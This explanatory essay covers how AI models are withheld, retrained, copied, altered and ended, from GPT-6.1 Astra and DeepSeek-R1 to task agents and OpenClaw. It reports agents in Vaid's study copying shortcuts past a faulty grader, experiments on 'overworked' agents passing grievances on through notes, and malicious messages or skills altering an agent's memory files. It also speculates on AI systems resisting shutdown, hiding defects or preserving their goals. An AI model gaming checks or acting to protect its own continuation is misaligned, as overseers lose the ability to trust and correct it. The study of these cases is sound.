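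Headlines described GPT-6.1 Astra's release as shelved, cancelled or scrapped. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, attributes the decision to a failure to meet safety standards. Cancelling a release still leaves OpenAI with the weights, and it can run the model for its own staff, store it, train it further or delete it. Withholding a model therefore doesn't in itself delete or modify it, and it isn't retirement because public access never began.

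OpenAI briefly paused training of its most capable systems and resumed after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Then, on 17 November, it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents as OpenAI's new model for the hardest projects.

It is unclear whether OpenAI built GPT-6.2 from GPT-6.1. It announced the two models only seven weeks apart and had paused training around that time, so further training of an existing model looks more likely than a new base trained from scratch. But OpenAI could have started on a new base months earlier. If it reused GPT-6.1's base, paying customers are now using much of the withheld model. If it continued from GPT-6.1's finished weights, it modified the model in the ordinary sense, and the behaviour it was trying to train out was part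 of what had made GPT-6.1 different from its predecessor.

Suppose GPT-6.1 had a goal that OpenAI didn't want, though the reported tests don't establish that it does. Further training might remove the goal but keep most of the model's weights in use in a successful product, while storage would preserve the goal in a file that nobody runs. Someone who thinks AI systems want to survive would have to say which outcome GPT-6.1 should prefer, and the answer could well be different for a model whose goals OpenAI was happy with.

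GPT-6.1 also had no paying customers to speak up for it, as GPT-4o did, and OpenAI owed nobody notice of its withdrawal.

### What the owner provides

Having an owner has some benefits for a closed model. People on X could goad Grok into saying terrible things, but they could not retrain it, whereas strangers can retrain an open-weight model. Someone who found a gap in Fable 5's safeguards did not get a copy of the model, so they could not strip out the remaining safeguards.

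The owner also pays for the chips and electricity, usually out of what customers pay to use the model. It pays for staff too. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its cybersecurity safeguards. When the government stopped Fable 5, staff spent over two weeks getting it back. They were protecting a product, but their work would also have served the interests of an AI system that wanted to stay in service.

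The same arrangement means that when the owner makes a mistake or follows a government order, no independent copy of the model keeps running unchanged unless someone has stolen the weights.

Anthropic chooses to ask the model what it would like, and the system card reports that Mythos 5.1 often prioritized being consulted about variants of itself with the safeguards removed. The model also often noted that its positive answers about itself might be a product of its training, which is a reason to be cautious about relying on them. Anthropic could still make these variants even if the model's answers were perfectly reliable.

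## An open-weight model copied and rewritten by strangers: DeepSeek-R1

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. In doing so, it gave up most of the control that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have over their closed models. R1 came close to the best closed reasoning models at a much lower cost. Investors sold shares in American chip makers, and Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value in one day, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*.

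DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, copy, change and sell the model as long as they keep the licence notice. In Wright's terms, people who download R1 therefore have both the power and the right to alter it.

R1 was already an altered version of DeepSeek's base model, V3. DeepSeek gave V3 thousands of examples of conversational reasoning, then trained it further by rewarding good answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a later stage that aimed to make the model more helpful and harmless. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can continue the training with different examples and rewards.

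DeepSeek also published six smaller models, with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion weights. It made them by fine-tuning open models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on answers that R1 had written, a technique called distillation. The smaller models imitate R1's reasoning but contain none of its weights, so they would still exist if someone deleted every copy of R1.

Most people who wanted R1 got it from Hugging Face, an American company whose website is the main place for sharing open models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed the site's internal records, counting at most one download of a model per user per day. Of the models created between August 2024 and August 2025, R1 was the most popular, with 2.8% of downloads. DeepSeek's models together had 9.6%. An account called lmstudio-community, which mainly repackages other developers'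 models for people to run on their own computers, had 16.4%. Many users therefore get a model from someone who had no part in training it.

### What Perplexity changed

R1 avoided many subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested this with 646 political prompts in Mandarin, sent through DeepSeek's own service in February and March 2025. In some cases the service returned only an error message, "Content Exists Risk". The error probably came from a filter on DeepSeek's servers, so it would not appear when someone ran R1 on their own machine.

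Other refusals are built into the downloaded weights. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) collected prompts that R1 refused but other models answered, and concluded that DeepSeek's training choices had probably shaped the refusals. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) compared Meta's Llama 3.3 with a version that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's answers. The original Llama would discuss Taiwan, human rights and the Chinese political system, but DeepSeek's version refused, apparently because it had picked up Chinese political limits from R1's answers.

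Perplexity, an American company that runs an AI search engine, wanted R1's reasoning without those limits. In a blog post that eWeek quotes, its team wrote that it couldn't use the model "without first mitigating its bias and censorship". The company identified sensitive topics, fine-tuned R1 to answer questions about them and published the new weights in February 2025, and DeepSeek had no power to stop it. Perplexity called the result R1 1776, after the year of American independence.

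According to the Hugging Face page for *R1 1776*, Perplexity tested the model on its own set of more than 1,000 examples in several languages. Human annotators and other language models judged how often it dodged a question or gave an overly sanitised answer. Perplexity also compared it with the original R1 on standard tests, which *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* says included MMLU (general knowledge) and AIME 2024 (a mathematics competition). R1 1776 did about as well as R1, which suggests that an outsider can change one part of a model's behaviour without obvious damage to the rest.

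Perplexity chose its own tests, however, and they mostly measured whether R1 1776 would answer. A model can answer every question and still favour one side, so the results are weak evidence for the company's claim that the model's answers are "unbiased".

Rager and colleagues used an automated search to look for topics that a model refuses to discuss, and applied it to a smaller R1 1776 with 70 billion weights. They found that the model's refusals depended on how precisely its weights were stored. At 16 bits per weight, it discussed the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989, but it refused after the researchers rounded the same weights to 8 bits. The 8-bit version refused ten groups of topics in all, none of which the 16-bit version refused.

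Developers often round weights this way, which they call quantization, to halve the memory a model needs. Perplexity had done it too. An engineer there confirmed that its paid service was running the 8-bit version, although Perplexity had evaluated the 16-bit one. The company fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

One plausible explanation is that Perplexity's training had moved the weights only a short distance from values that produced refusals, and that rounding moved some of them back. If so, a model's earlier tendencies could survive a modification that appears to have worked, which matters for any argument about what AI systems might try to protect. But the evidence comes from one model and one kind of behaviour, and nobody has shown that anything as complicated as a goal would survive in the same way.

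### Why DeepSeek can't take R1 back

A downloaded model is an ordinary file that can run without contacting DeepSeek and doesn't change when DeepSeek changes its own copy. The company published an updated R1 in May 2025, but anyone who had saved the January version still had it. If DeepSeek deleted its Hugging Face page, downloads from that page would stop, but existing copies would not change.

This has already happened with another popular model. Runway, an American company, took down its page for the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 in August 2024, and other people uploaded copies. Longpre and colleagues ranked models created on the site over the following year. A page called "stable-diffusion-v1-5" came second, behind R1, with 2.4% of downloads. Another, with "archive" added to the name, had 1.1%.

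A simple calculation shows how hard it would be to get rid of a model entirely. Suppose that N people have copies, and that each of them independently deletes theirs with probability q when the developer asks. The chance that no copy is left is

P(all deleted) = q^N

If 1,000 people have copies and each is 99% likely to comply, the chance that all of them comply is about 1 in 23,000. On average, ten copies would remain, and any one of them could be copied thousands of times. Real holders don't act independently, since a court or a hosting company can remove many copies at once. But neither can easily find a copy on a disk in someone's office.

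Perplexity fine-tuned R1 to stop refusing political requests, and did so openly and for a reason that many people would support. Outsiders can use the same method to make an open-weight model stop refusing dangerous requests. Anthropic sets the classifiers around Fable 5, but someone who has R1 decides which filters, if any, to run with it.

The original R1 will almost certainly exist for as long as people keep old files, whereas OpenAI has not promised to keep GPT-4o that long. But thousands of people can change their own copies of R1 in any way they like. If R1 had values that it wanted to preserve, modification would threaten them far more than deletion would. The altered copies might not object to the changes, though. R1 1776 would have no reason to want Perplexity's changes reversed if it valued the openness they had given it.

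It is also unclear what R1 would gain from joining other AI systems against their developers. DeepSeek can't switch off the copies that other people hold, so weakening DeepSeek wouldn't free them. Whoever runs a copy, such as a university or a hobbyist, controls that copy.

### How models change as people pass them on

By November 2025, R1 1776's Hugging Face page listed 11 fine-tuned versions and 12 quantized ones, along with 57,030 downloads in the previous month. Hugging Face records such versions when their makers say which model they built them from.

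*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses these records to draw the family trees of 1.86 million models. One tree begins with Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM. Eighteen models come directly from it, five of them fine-tuned and the rest quantized. Only two of the eighteen have descendants, but the tree contains 147 models over five generations. Some lines on the site run to nearly 40 generations.

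Laufer and colleagues compared models using the information on their pages, such as licence, languages and intended task. A derived model had a different licence from its parent in 14.98% of 320,065 pairs, and a different task in 23%. New licences tended to be more permissive. Google's Gemma licence restricts some uses and requires people to pass its terms on, but developers who altered Gemma models often published the results under the MIT licence, which has no such restrictions. The researchers point out that this may break the original terms, and suggest that pressure towards openness is stronger than the fear of legal action.

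If 14.98% of licences changed at every generation, about 44% of lines would still have the original licence after five generations. The real rate surely varies from family to family. Even so, a developer who relies on licence terms to control what happens to a model should expect that many later users will never see those terms.

Laufer and colleagues also found that two models fine-tuned from the same parent tended to resemble each other more than either resembled the parent. If the changes were random, each model would tend to resemble the parent more than the other model. People seem to want similar things from the models they alter, such as English text, so they change them in similar ways. Some of the resemblance may come from shared software. About 30% of the altered models have descriptions containing phrases like "automatically generated", and their descriptions are roughly half as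 long as those of their parents.

This study is better evidence of what people do with models than of how the models behave. The researchers didn't compare weights or test whether a model's safeguards and political views carry over to versions made from it, and they missed any model whose maker didn't record its origin. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that copies of one model will stay alike. People who imagine AI systems cooperating often start with identical copies, which might cooperate easily because they have the same goals. Once strangers have fine-tuned those copies for different jobs, their common origin is a weak reason to expect them to agree.

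Most altered models attract few users. Longpre and colleagues took the 200 most downloaded models in each of 265 weeks, 2,875 different models in all. These were about 0.3% of the 851,000 models in the main dataset but had 49.6% of all downloads. Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* found a similar pattern in July 2026. Among the 3,000 most downloaded models, the top 100 had 53.4% of that group's downloads.

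The makers of popular models have changed more than the inequality in downloads might suggest. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had between 40% and 60% of downloads. Hugging Face (2026) reports that individuals and groups without a clear national base accounted for about half of all downloads over the past four years.

R1's release started much of the enthusiasm for Chinese open models, but strangers now do more of their rewriting on Alibaba's Qwen family. By summer 2026, people had made 151,448 models from Qwen, according to a Hugging Face report that Constellation Research quotes. That was 2.6 times the total made from Meta's models, and 82,506 had been made from Google's. Developers were adding 180 to 210 Qwen-based models a day, and Alibaba could hardly review them all, even if it had the power to reject any. Despite Qwen's popularity, closed models still lead AISI's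 evaluations.

### Storing a copy and running one

These numbers count files, which may not be running anywhere. Download figures are a poor guide to how many copies are running. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a survey of open models, uses cumulative downloads as its main measure of adoption, but Longpre and colleagues warn that old software inflates the counts by fetching models that nobody uses. For instance, a program called vLLM automatically downloads a small model, OPT-125M, when its developers test new code.

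If a model has N weights and stores each one in b bits, the chips that run it need this much memory to hold them:

memory in bytes = N × b / 8

R1 has 671 billion weights, which take up 671 GB at 8 bits each. A common type of server has eight chips. With 80 GB of memory per chip, it holds 640 GB, which is too little for the weights. Eight newer chips with 141 GB each hold 1,128 GB, leaving 457 GB for conversations and other working data. R1 uses only about 37 billion of its weights to produce each token, but it may need different ones for the next token, so the server normally keeps them all in memory.

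The choice of version makes a large difference to who can run it.

| Version | Bits per weight | Memory for the weights | Smallest set of chips that could hold them |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 1776, as Perplexity published it | 16 | 1,342 GB | Ten with 141 GB each |
| R1 | 8 | 671 GB | Five with 141 GB each |
| R1, compressed further | 4 | 336 GB | Five with 80 GB each |
| Distilled model with 70 billion weights | 8 | 70 GB | One with 80 GB |
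| Distilled model with 8 billion weights | 4 | 4 GB | The memory of many ordinary laptops |

These are minimums, because the chips must also hold the conversation in memory. Five 141 GB chips would have only 34 GB left after loading R1, so an operator would probably use all eight in the server.

Renting those eight chips for a day costs 8 × 24 = 192 times the hourly price of one chip. That price depends on the supplier, the chip and the length of the contract. At an assumed $3 an hour per chip, renting all eight would cost $576 a day, or $17,280 for 30 days. Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026) lists extra public storage from $12 per terabyte a month, or about $8 a month for the 671 GB file. At these prices, running R1 for a month costs more than 2,000 times as much as storing it.

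An idle server costs about as much to rent as a busy one, so whoever pays for an idle one has a good reason to shut it down. R1's weights are safe from being lost because so many people can afford to store them, but its running instances depend on the smaller group of people who have chips and a use for the model.

R1's position still differs from that of Claude Opus 3, whose weights are also safe in storage. Opus 3 runs only when Anthropic allows it, but anyone with a few hundred dollars could start a copy of R1, give it a job and delete it the same day. The small distilled models are even cheaper, and people can use them at home, sometimes as the model behind a personal agent.

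### The website that most people copy from

Anyone may copy R1, but most people get it from one website, Hugging Face. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) described the site as a possible "chokepoint" for AI policy. It had about 300,000 collections of model files then and now hosts more than three million models.

Developers who publish on the site must work within its limits on storage and download speed. In August 2026, Ai2 (2026), an American research institute that releases its models and training data openly, announced an agreement with Hugging Face that roughly tripled its storage to nearly two petabytes, enough for almost 3,000 copies of R1 at 8 bits. Hugging Face also exempted Ai2's traffic from its standard limits. Developers can thus depend heavily on the company's terms even when their models are free for anyone to use.

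A new owner may soon set those terms. On 3 September 2026, Nvidia confirmed that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that the site would keep hosting open models "from every model builder" and would not require people to use Nvidia's chips, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026). Sceptics replied that Nvidia could make models on the site work best on its own chips without banning competing ones.

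American competition officials had a similar concern and asked whether the purchase would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Their questions don't mean that they will try to block the deal, which Nvidia expects to complete in the first half of 2027.

Then, in November, Huang resigned. Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, promised to "keep fighting for open-source AI" whoever ran Nvidia. Huang returned after eleven days, according to the German news report *NVIDIA-Aktie und die Rückkehr von Jensen Huang*. But during those days the person who had made Nvidia's promises about the site no longer ran the company, which is why a chief executive's promise is less secure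 than a licence that already covers a file on someone's disk.

A new owner of the site could remove models, slow downloads or charge more for storage. A government could also order the site to restrict some models. In July 2026, 25 companies, including Hugging Face and Microsoft, signed a letter asking the US government not to impose undue limits on open-weight models. Such restrictions would hurt people who download a model each time they start a new server and make altered versions such as R1 1776 harder to find. Small projects would probably be affected most, because fewer people have saved copies of them.

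Hugging Face couldn't erase R1 itself because it has been copied too widely, and people could also get it from similar sites such as Alibaba's ModelScope. People with a copy on their own disk don't need these sites, but they do need chips to run it, and Nvidia has more than half of the market for the graphics chips used in AI data centres.

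## Agents that last for one task: the overwork experiment

People often use a capable model as a task agent, whether they rent it from Anthropic or run R1 on their own chips. They give one instance a job and some tools, and close it when the job is done. The agent may last only a few minutes, even though the weights it runs on stay in service for a year or more.

### From the first instruction to the final report

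*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) describes an agent whose job is to rescue a failed physics simulation on a shared scientific computer. Such a job starts when someone writes an instruction. A program puts it in a new context with a description of each tool the agent may use. The agent might have tools for reading error messages, changing the simulation's settings and resubmitting the simulation. When the model writes a request to see the error messages, the program fetches them, adds them to the context and runs the model on the longer text. This continues until the model writes that it has finished, the program reaches a limit or someone stops it.

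The program then closes the context. The laboratory keeps the new settings, the results and the agent's report. It may also keep a log of each step and notes for later agents.

For a larger job, an agent can start other agents, each with its own context and part of the work. These agents send back their results and then end. Another AI system may therefore be able to end an agent, though a person can usually stop the whole group.

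Agents can also use up their budget. In tests that OpenAI ran in 2026, each agent had a limited allowance of tokens and ended when it ran out, according to One Useful Thing's *Agency and Agents*. Long-lived agents are expensive because the model has to take account of the whole context at every step. If the context begins with c₀ tokens and each step adds m more, then over k steps the model reads

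total tokens read = k × c₀ + m × k(k − 1)/2

A hypothetical agent that starts with 5,000 tokens and adds 2,000 at each step reads 2.7 million tokens over 50 steps. If the program ends it after 25 steps and starts a second agent with a 1,000-token note about the work so far, the two agents together read about 1.5 million. Discounts for reused text make the saving in money smaller than these totals suggest, but a short note can still replace a long memory at lower cost, provided it contains what the second agent needs.

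### Thirty thousand at a time

Anthropic said in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents had been doing research and engineering work at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August, as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports. If that number held steady, the number that ended each day depends on how long they lasted:

agents ending per day = agents running at once × 24 / average life in hours

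If the agents lasted an hour on average, 720,000 of them would have ended each day, or 30,000 if they lasted a whole day. Even at the lower figure, model retirements seem very rare by comparison.

In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the median stretch of unsupervised work lasted around 45 seconds, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Only one stretch in a thousand lasted longer than about 25 minutes in October 2025, and by January that threshold had risen to over 45 minutes. Anthropic found that the longest stretches became somewhat shorter after mid-January. It suggested that new users had changed the mix of work, and that people had returned from hobby projects to more narrowly defined tasks.

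An agent can last much longer than one of these stretches, because it may pause to wait for someone's reply and then carry on. Agents that work this way need people as well as chips, if only to answer their questions. At Anthropic, agents spend 80% of the time in Claude sessions waiting for a person, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. Agents' total working hours at the company overtook those of its staff in March 2026 and were six times as high by August. The company concluded that its employees' attention had become the main constraint.

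Software does most of the supervising. Mint reports that a monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out. In August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or at least 21,000. Another system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passes around 50 of them to people.

### What ending an agent deletes

Closing a task agent doesn't change the model's weights and may not delete the context. If the program saved the text, someone can load it into the same model a week later, and the model will continue with the same probabilities as if it had never stopped.

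The model also computes nothing for an agent that is waiting for a reply. An agent whose user has gone to lunch is, for the moment, in the same condition as one whose user will never come back. The second agent ends for good only when someone deletes its saved context, or when the developer retires the model so that the text can continue only on a different one.

This makes it hard to say what a task agent would lose by ending. If the agent working on the physics simulation wants only to get it running, and a second agent finishes the job using good notes, the first has lost nothing it wanted. Replacement could even help if the second agent is better at physics.

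DeBardeleben argues that such an agent has no career or professional standing to protect. Any continuity between model calls usually comes from the surrounding software, and most systems in use today have no lasting preferences about themselves. He worries about discipline because a scientist who hid a fault in a simulation by loosening an error check would know that someone might find out later, but an agent that did the same would have no future that discovery could harm.

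The same fact gives the agent little reason to join an alliance against humans, because any reward would probably arrive after the agent had ended. One could object that instances of the same model share weights, and that training might have made them care about the model's future. An instance could then act to benefit later instances that it would never meet. DeBardeleben accepts that future systems could develop a lasting interest in continuing to operate. He warns developers against deliberately creating that interest, because the system might then resist shutdown or conceal its defects.

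### Worker C and the endless revisions

Agents that last for only one task can still react to what happens during it. *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, a February 2026 newsletter post from Free Systems, reports an experiment in which the political economist Andrew Hall and the economists Alex Imas and Jeremy Nguyen tested whether bad working conditions would change the political attitudes that agents expressed.

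The researchers ran 3,680 sessions with three models: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. They told each agent in its instructions that it was "Worker C" in a team of four and had to summarise a technical document according to strict criteria. They varied four things independently.

| What varied | Versions | Reported effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Quick acceptance with clear feedback; or five to six rounds of revision with no useful explanation | Less stated faith in the system after repeated revision |
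| Pay | Equal; unequal by performance; unequal by coin flip; or skewed towards a system operated by a human | No big differences |
| Manager | Respectful and collaborative; or curt and hierarchical | No big differences |
| Stakes | No mention of consequences; or a warning that low performers might be "shut down and replaced" | No separate figure in the text |

In the harsher version of the work, which the researchers called "grind", the manager rejected the agent's summaries even though they were adequate, replying each time only that the work "still isn't fully meeting the rubric".

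These conditions form 2 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 32 combinations, with an average of 115 sessions each. Because the researchers tested every combination, they could compare the grind sessions with the light ones while the effects of pay, manager and stakes roughly balanced out.

Each agent then completed a survey, rating its agreement with political statements on a scale from 1 to 7. The statements covered the legitimacy of the system, redistribution, inequality, labour unions, meritocracy and what companies owe to AI. The agents also wrote tweets and opinion articles about their experience.

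Agents that had done grind work were more likely to question the system's legitimacy. The largest change was greater agreement that "society needs radical restructuring". In the agents' tweets and articles, the words "unionize" and "hierarchy" most distinguished the grind sessions from the light ones.

The average shift was only about 2% to 5% of the scale. If that refers to the six points between 1 and 7, it is between 0.12 and 0.3 of a point. The researchers also give the result as Cohen's d, which compares a difference between two averages with the usual spread of answers:

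d = (average after grind work − average after light work) / standard deviation

Sonnet 4.5 had the largest effect, with d at about −0.6. Suppose its average was 4.0 after light work and 3.7 after grind work, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The difference is −0.3, and dividing by 0.5 gives −0.6. If answers in both groups follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen grind session would show less faith in the system than a randomly chosen light session about 66% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

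The researchers can reasonably call Sonnet's result "medium to large", since a d of 0.5 is conventionally medium and 0.8 is large. But instances of one model tend to give similar answers, which makes the standard deviation small and d large. A shift of 0.6 standard deviations may therefore be a minor change of opinion, even if it is large compared with how much Sonnet's answers usually vary.

Sonnet also became more supportive of redistribution and unions, more critical of inequality and more inclined to agree that AI companies should treat their models fairly. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro did not. The thousands of sessions show fairly precisely how these models responded, but they cover only three models, and on most of the survey the models differed in whether the work affected their answers at all.

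It is also unclear which part of the grind mattered. The agents repeated a task, their manager treated them unreasonably, and by the time of the survey they had a longer record of complaints and rejections in their context. The pay conditions, by contrast, differed only in an announcement after the task. The researchers could have separated some of these causes by giving other agents six rounds of equally repetitive work with helpful feedback.

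### What happened when the stakes included shutdown

Press reports gave the threat of replacement a larger role than the published result supports. Futurism's *Being a Crappy Boss to AI Chatbots* describes models that began complaining after warnings of "increasingly cruel punishments", including shutdown. Mint's *Can AI agents of the world unite?*, an opinion article, lists the threat among the pressures that made agents start talking like Marxists.

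Only half the agents received the threat, and the researchers assigned it independently of the work, so some agents with light work received it and some with grind work didn't. The threat therefore can't explain the average difference between grind and light work.

The post reports no big differences from how people "treated or compensated" the models, and calls the nature of the work the key driver. It is unclear whether "treated" covers the threat as well as the manager's tone. The post would probably have mentioned a large effect from the threat, but a small one remains possible.

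If all AI systems share a grievance because humans can shut them down, reminding an agent that it can be shut down is an obvious way to bring that grievance out. Hall and his colleagues did this in half of their sessions, but six pointless rejections seem to have had more effect.

The pay experiment came close to testing resentment of humans directly. In one version, Worker C learned that a human-operated system had received a larger share of the credits, but this made no big difference either. Unequal pay may have been too weak a provocation, since the credits were of no use to an agent that was about to end.

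Many humans also support redistribution and unions, and an agent that wanted both might side with human workers against a company's owners, so the agents' complaints did not set AI against humanity. Only the statements about what companies owe to AI were specific to AI systems, and Sonnet was the only model whose answers to them changed noticeably.

The threat also did not change the agents' structural position. Sonnet sessions with and without the warning used the same weights, belonged to the same experiment and ended when the researchers had finished with them. They differed only in whether the agent's context mentioned shutdown. The results fit Wright's distinction between location and consciousness well, since the agents' expressed attitudes changed while their location stayed the same.

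### Playing the part of a tired worker

Hall hypothesizes that repeated, unexplained rejection pushes a model into the persona of someone with an unpleasant job. Models learn from a great deal of human writing about bad jobs, including some that recommends unions. Hall does not claim that the agents acquired political beliefs. Futurism quotes him as saying that whatever is going on is "happening at more of a role-playing level".

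A reader who commented on Imas's copy of *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* took the objection further, arguing that people's class consciousness depends on their material interests, their bodies and their need to earn a living, and that agents have none of these. In the reader's view, the model's situation resembled stories about frustrated workers, and the model continued the story.

Other research on political surveys gives the objection some support. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that academic audits have found that models' answers depend more on the prompt than on the model. The six rounds of rejection become part of the survey prompt, so they probably have some effect on the answers.

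The objection is even stronger because a task agent's experience of those six rounds consists of text in its context. If the researchers had pasted exactly the same text into a new instance of the same model, that instance would have had the same probability of giving each answer, even though it had never summarised anything. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish the effect of hardship from the effect of a written record of hardship, and for a task agent the two may be the same.

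Hall and his colleagues reply that a persona can still matter in practice. An agent might decide an insurance claim, draw up a budget or choose which job applicants a company interviews, and it might shirk or sabotage work for a system it regards as unfair. They are right that an agent doesn't need sincere beliefs to do damage. But they assume that a small change in survey answers would carry over into decisions, and this experiment did not test that.

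Some evidence that tedious work affects what models do comes from an experiment on their choices rather than a survey. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) offered 20 models a choice between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, then had them carry out the one they chose. Some tasks were tedious, such as converting temperatures or alphabetizing words, and others were creative, such as writing crossword clues or metaphors. The models tended to choose the short version more often when the task was tedious, even when the tedious and creative tasks required the same amount of text.

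The gap was wider in more capable models, although the trend was only borderline when the researchers left out the Gemini family. This makes it harder to dismiss the reaction to dull work as an artifact of surveys. It is weak evidence about political views, because an agent can prefer alphabetising five words to alphabetising ten without wanting to change society.

Models also sometimes recognise that they are in an experiment. Hall and his colleagues found "clear evidence" of this in some of what the agents wrote, and they warn that it may limit what researchers can learn from such tests about agents at work. Comparing two groups removes the problem only if both are equally likely to notice. A manager who keeps rejecting good work without giving a reason, followed by a questionnaire about capitalism, may look more like a test than a manager who accepts the work.

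The direction of any error is uncertain, because an agent that recognises the test might give the rebellious answers it seems to call for, or it might become more careful. A useful check would be to give overworked agents an ordinary task, with no survey, and measure whether they do it worse. BirGün's *Baskı altında sürekli çalıştırılan yapay zekâlar Marksizme yöneldi*, a Turkish news report, says the researchers planned to study agents under more controlled conditions.

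### Notes to the next agent

Even if a grumpy persona affects an agent's work, it ought to disappear when the program closes the context. Hall and his colleagues ran a 320-session follow-up to test whether notes could preserve it. After the agents had worked under the various conditions, the researchers asked them to write two or three paragraphs for a future instance of themselves in a different setting, covering "the most important things you noticed, learned, or realized during this session".

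The researchers then gave the notes to new agents and assigned all of them light work. On average, those with notes from grind sessions expressed more radical attitudes than those with notes from light sessions, even though their own manager had treated them well. The researchers call this part more preliminary because it was smaller.

The notes rarely mentioned politics but almost always described the working conditions. In one, Gemini 3 Pro told the reader to "remember the feeling of having no voice" and to look for ways to appeal decisions. If there were none, the reader should "simply execute the task as given".

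According to the post, the agents wrote to later instances because the researchers had asked them to, in a request that also invited reflection. Futurism gives a more dramatic account, reporting that the agents used shared files to agitate with their co-workers. A company that asks its agents to record only which commands worked would probably get less emotional notes.

Still, agents at work pass on notes about what they have learned, often in what developers call a skills file, which can contain a persona alongside useful advice. Free Systems argues that companies are unlikely to read these files closely, since agents both write and use them. Strict filtering could remove the bad influence but might also remove the lessons that make the agents better at their jobs.

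A later study looked at what agents did after reading others' work, which is stronger evidence than a survey. Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School ran 17 experiments with six models, and Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #4* (2026) summarises the results. Vaid gave agents programming exercises with a faulty automated test and told them not to get round it. They could report the fault instead.

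In one experiment, 94% of agents broke the rules after seeing that the grading system had accepted a colleague's shortcut, compared with 4% of agents whose shared records contained only legitimate work. When a reviewing AI rejected almost every improper solution, 59 of 172 agents (34%) still broke the rules. In networks of 256 agents, rule-breaking grew from 11% to 30% over successive rounds after Vaid planted a violation, though warnings from agents that obeyed the rules slowed its spread.

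Vaid's study is a preprint about artificial exercises, and in most of them he introduced the first violation himself. But it shows how agents can pick up the same bad habit without being loyal to one another. Copying the shortcut helped an agent get its own work past the grader, and a warning in the shared record could also influence the agent.

The models also differed sharply. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted shortcut, while others were much more likely to copy the shortcut. Agents in a shared situation also acted differently from one another in OpenAI's security incident of July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reports that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part.

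Whoever controls the notes file has unusual power over a task agent. A company can change what its next agents do by editing a paragraph, and can erase the advice passed down from earlier agents by deleting the file. If someone keeps the file for months and loads it into every new instance, the result begins to resemble a personal agent, with a lasting memory and one owner.

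## A personal agent that depends on one owner: OpenClaw

OpenClaw is free software that turns a language model into a personal assistant. It runs on the owner's computer, takes requests through messaging services such as Telegram and Signal, and can handle email, edit files and run scheduled jobs. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published the first version in November 2025. By 2 March 2026 it had 247,000 stars (roughly, bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub.

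Some owners name their agents. Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead* describes its writer's daily use of one called Kyoshi and reports that it "feels continuous rather than transactional". Kyoshi was a series of instances that began and ended much as task agents do, and the continuity between them came from a folder of text files.

### Who controls which part

An OpenClaw agent has at least four parts, and no single party controls them all.

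| Part | What it does | Who can change or remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and memory files | Describe the persona, the owner and past work | The owner, the agent itself, and anyone else who can get at the files |
| Agent software | Assembles the context and runs the tools | The OpenClaw project for new versions, the owner for the installed copy |
| Model | Produces the words and the requests to use tools | The laboratory that rents it out, or the owner if it runs locally |
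| Accounts and payment | Give access to email, chat and the model | The owner, and each company that provides an account |

The files sit in a folder that OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* calls the agent's home. SOUL.md sets the persona and tone, USER.md holds the owner's preferences, and MEMORY.md holds lasting facts and decisions. Each day also has its own log. Passwords and transcripts of past sessions are elsewhere on the same machine.

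At the start of a session, the software copies the main files into the context. In OpenClaw's standard *SOUL.md template*, the model reads, "Each session, you wake up fresh." According to the template, the files are how the agent persists, and the agent may rewrite SOUL.md as long as it tells the user. An agent running on Claude can therefore edit the description of its own personality, although Claude cannot edit its own weights.

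The earlier formula for a model's next word can be split to show these parts:

P(next token | s, f, h, θ)

Here s is the software's own instructions, f is the text from the files, h is the current session and θ is the weights, as before. The owner can edit f in a minute and replace θ by choosing a different model. Other people can influence h whenever the agent reads their emails or web pages, and a malicious message may make the agent also change f. Strangers also publish skills for OpenClaw, and Cisco's security researchers found that one sent data out without the user's knowledge.

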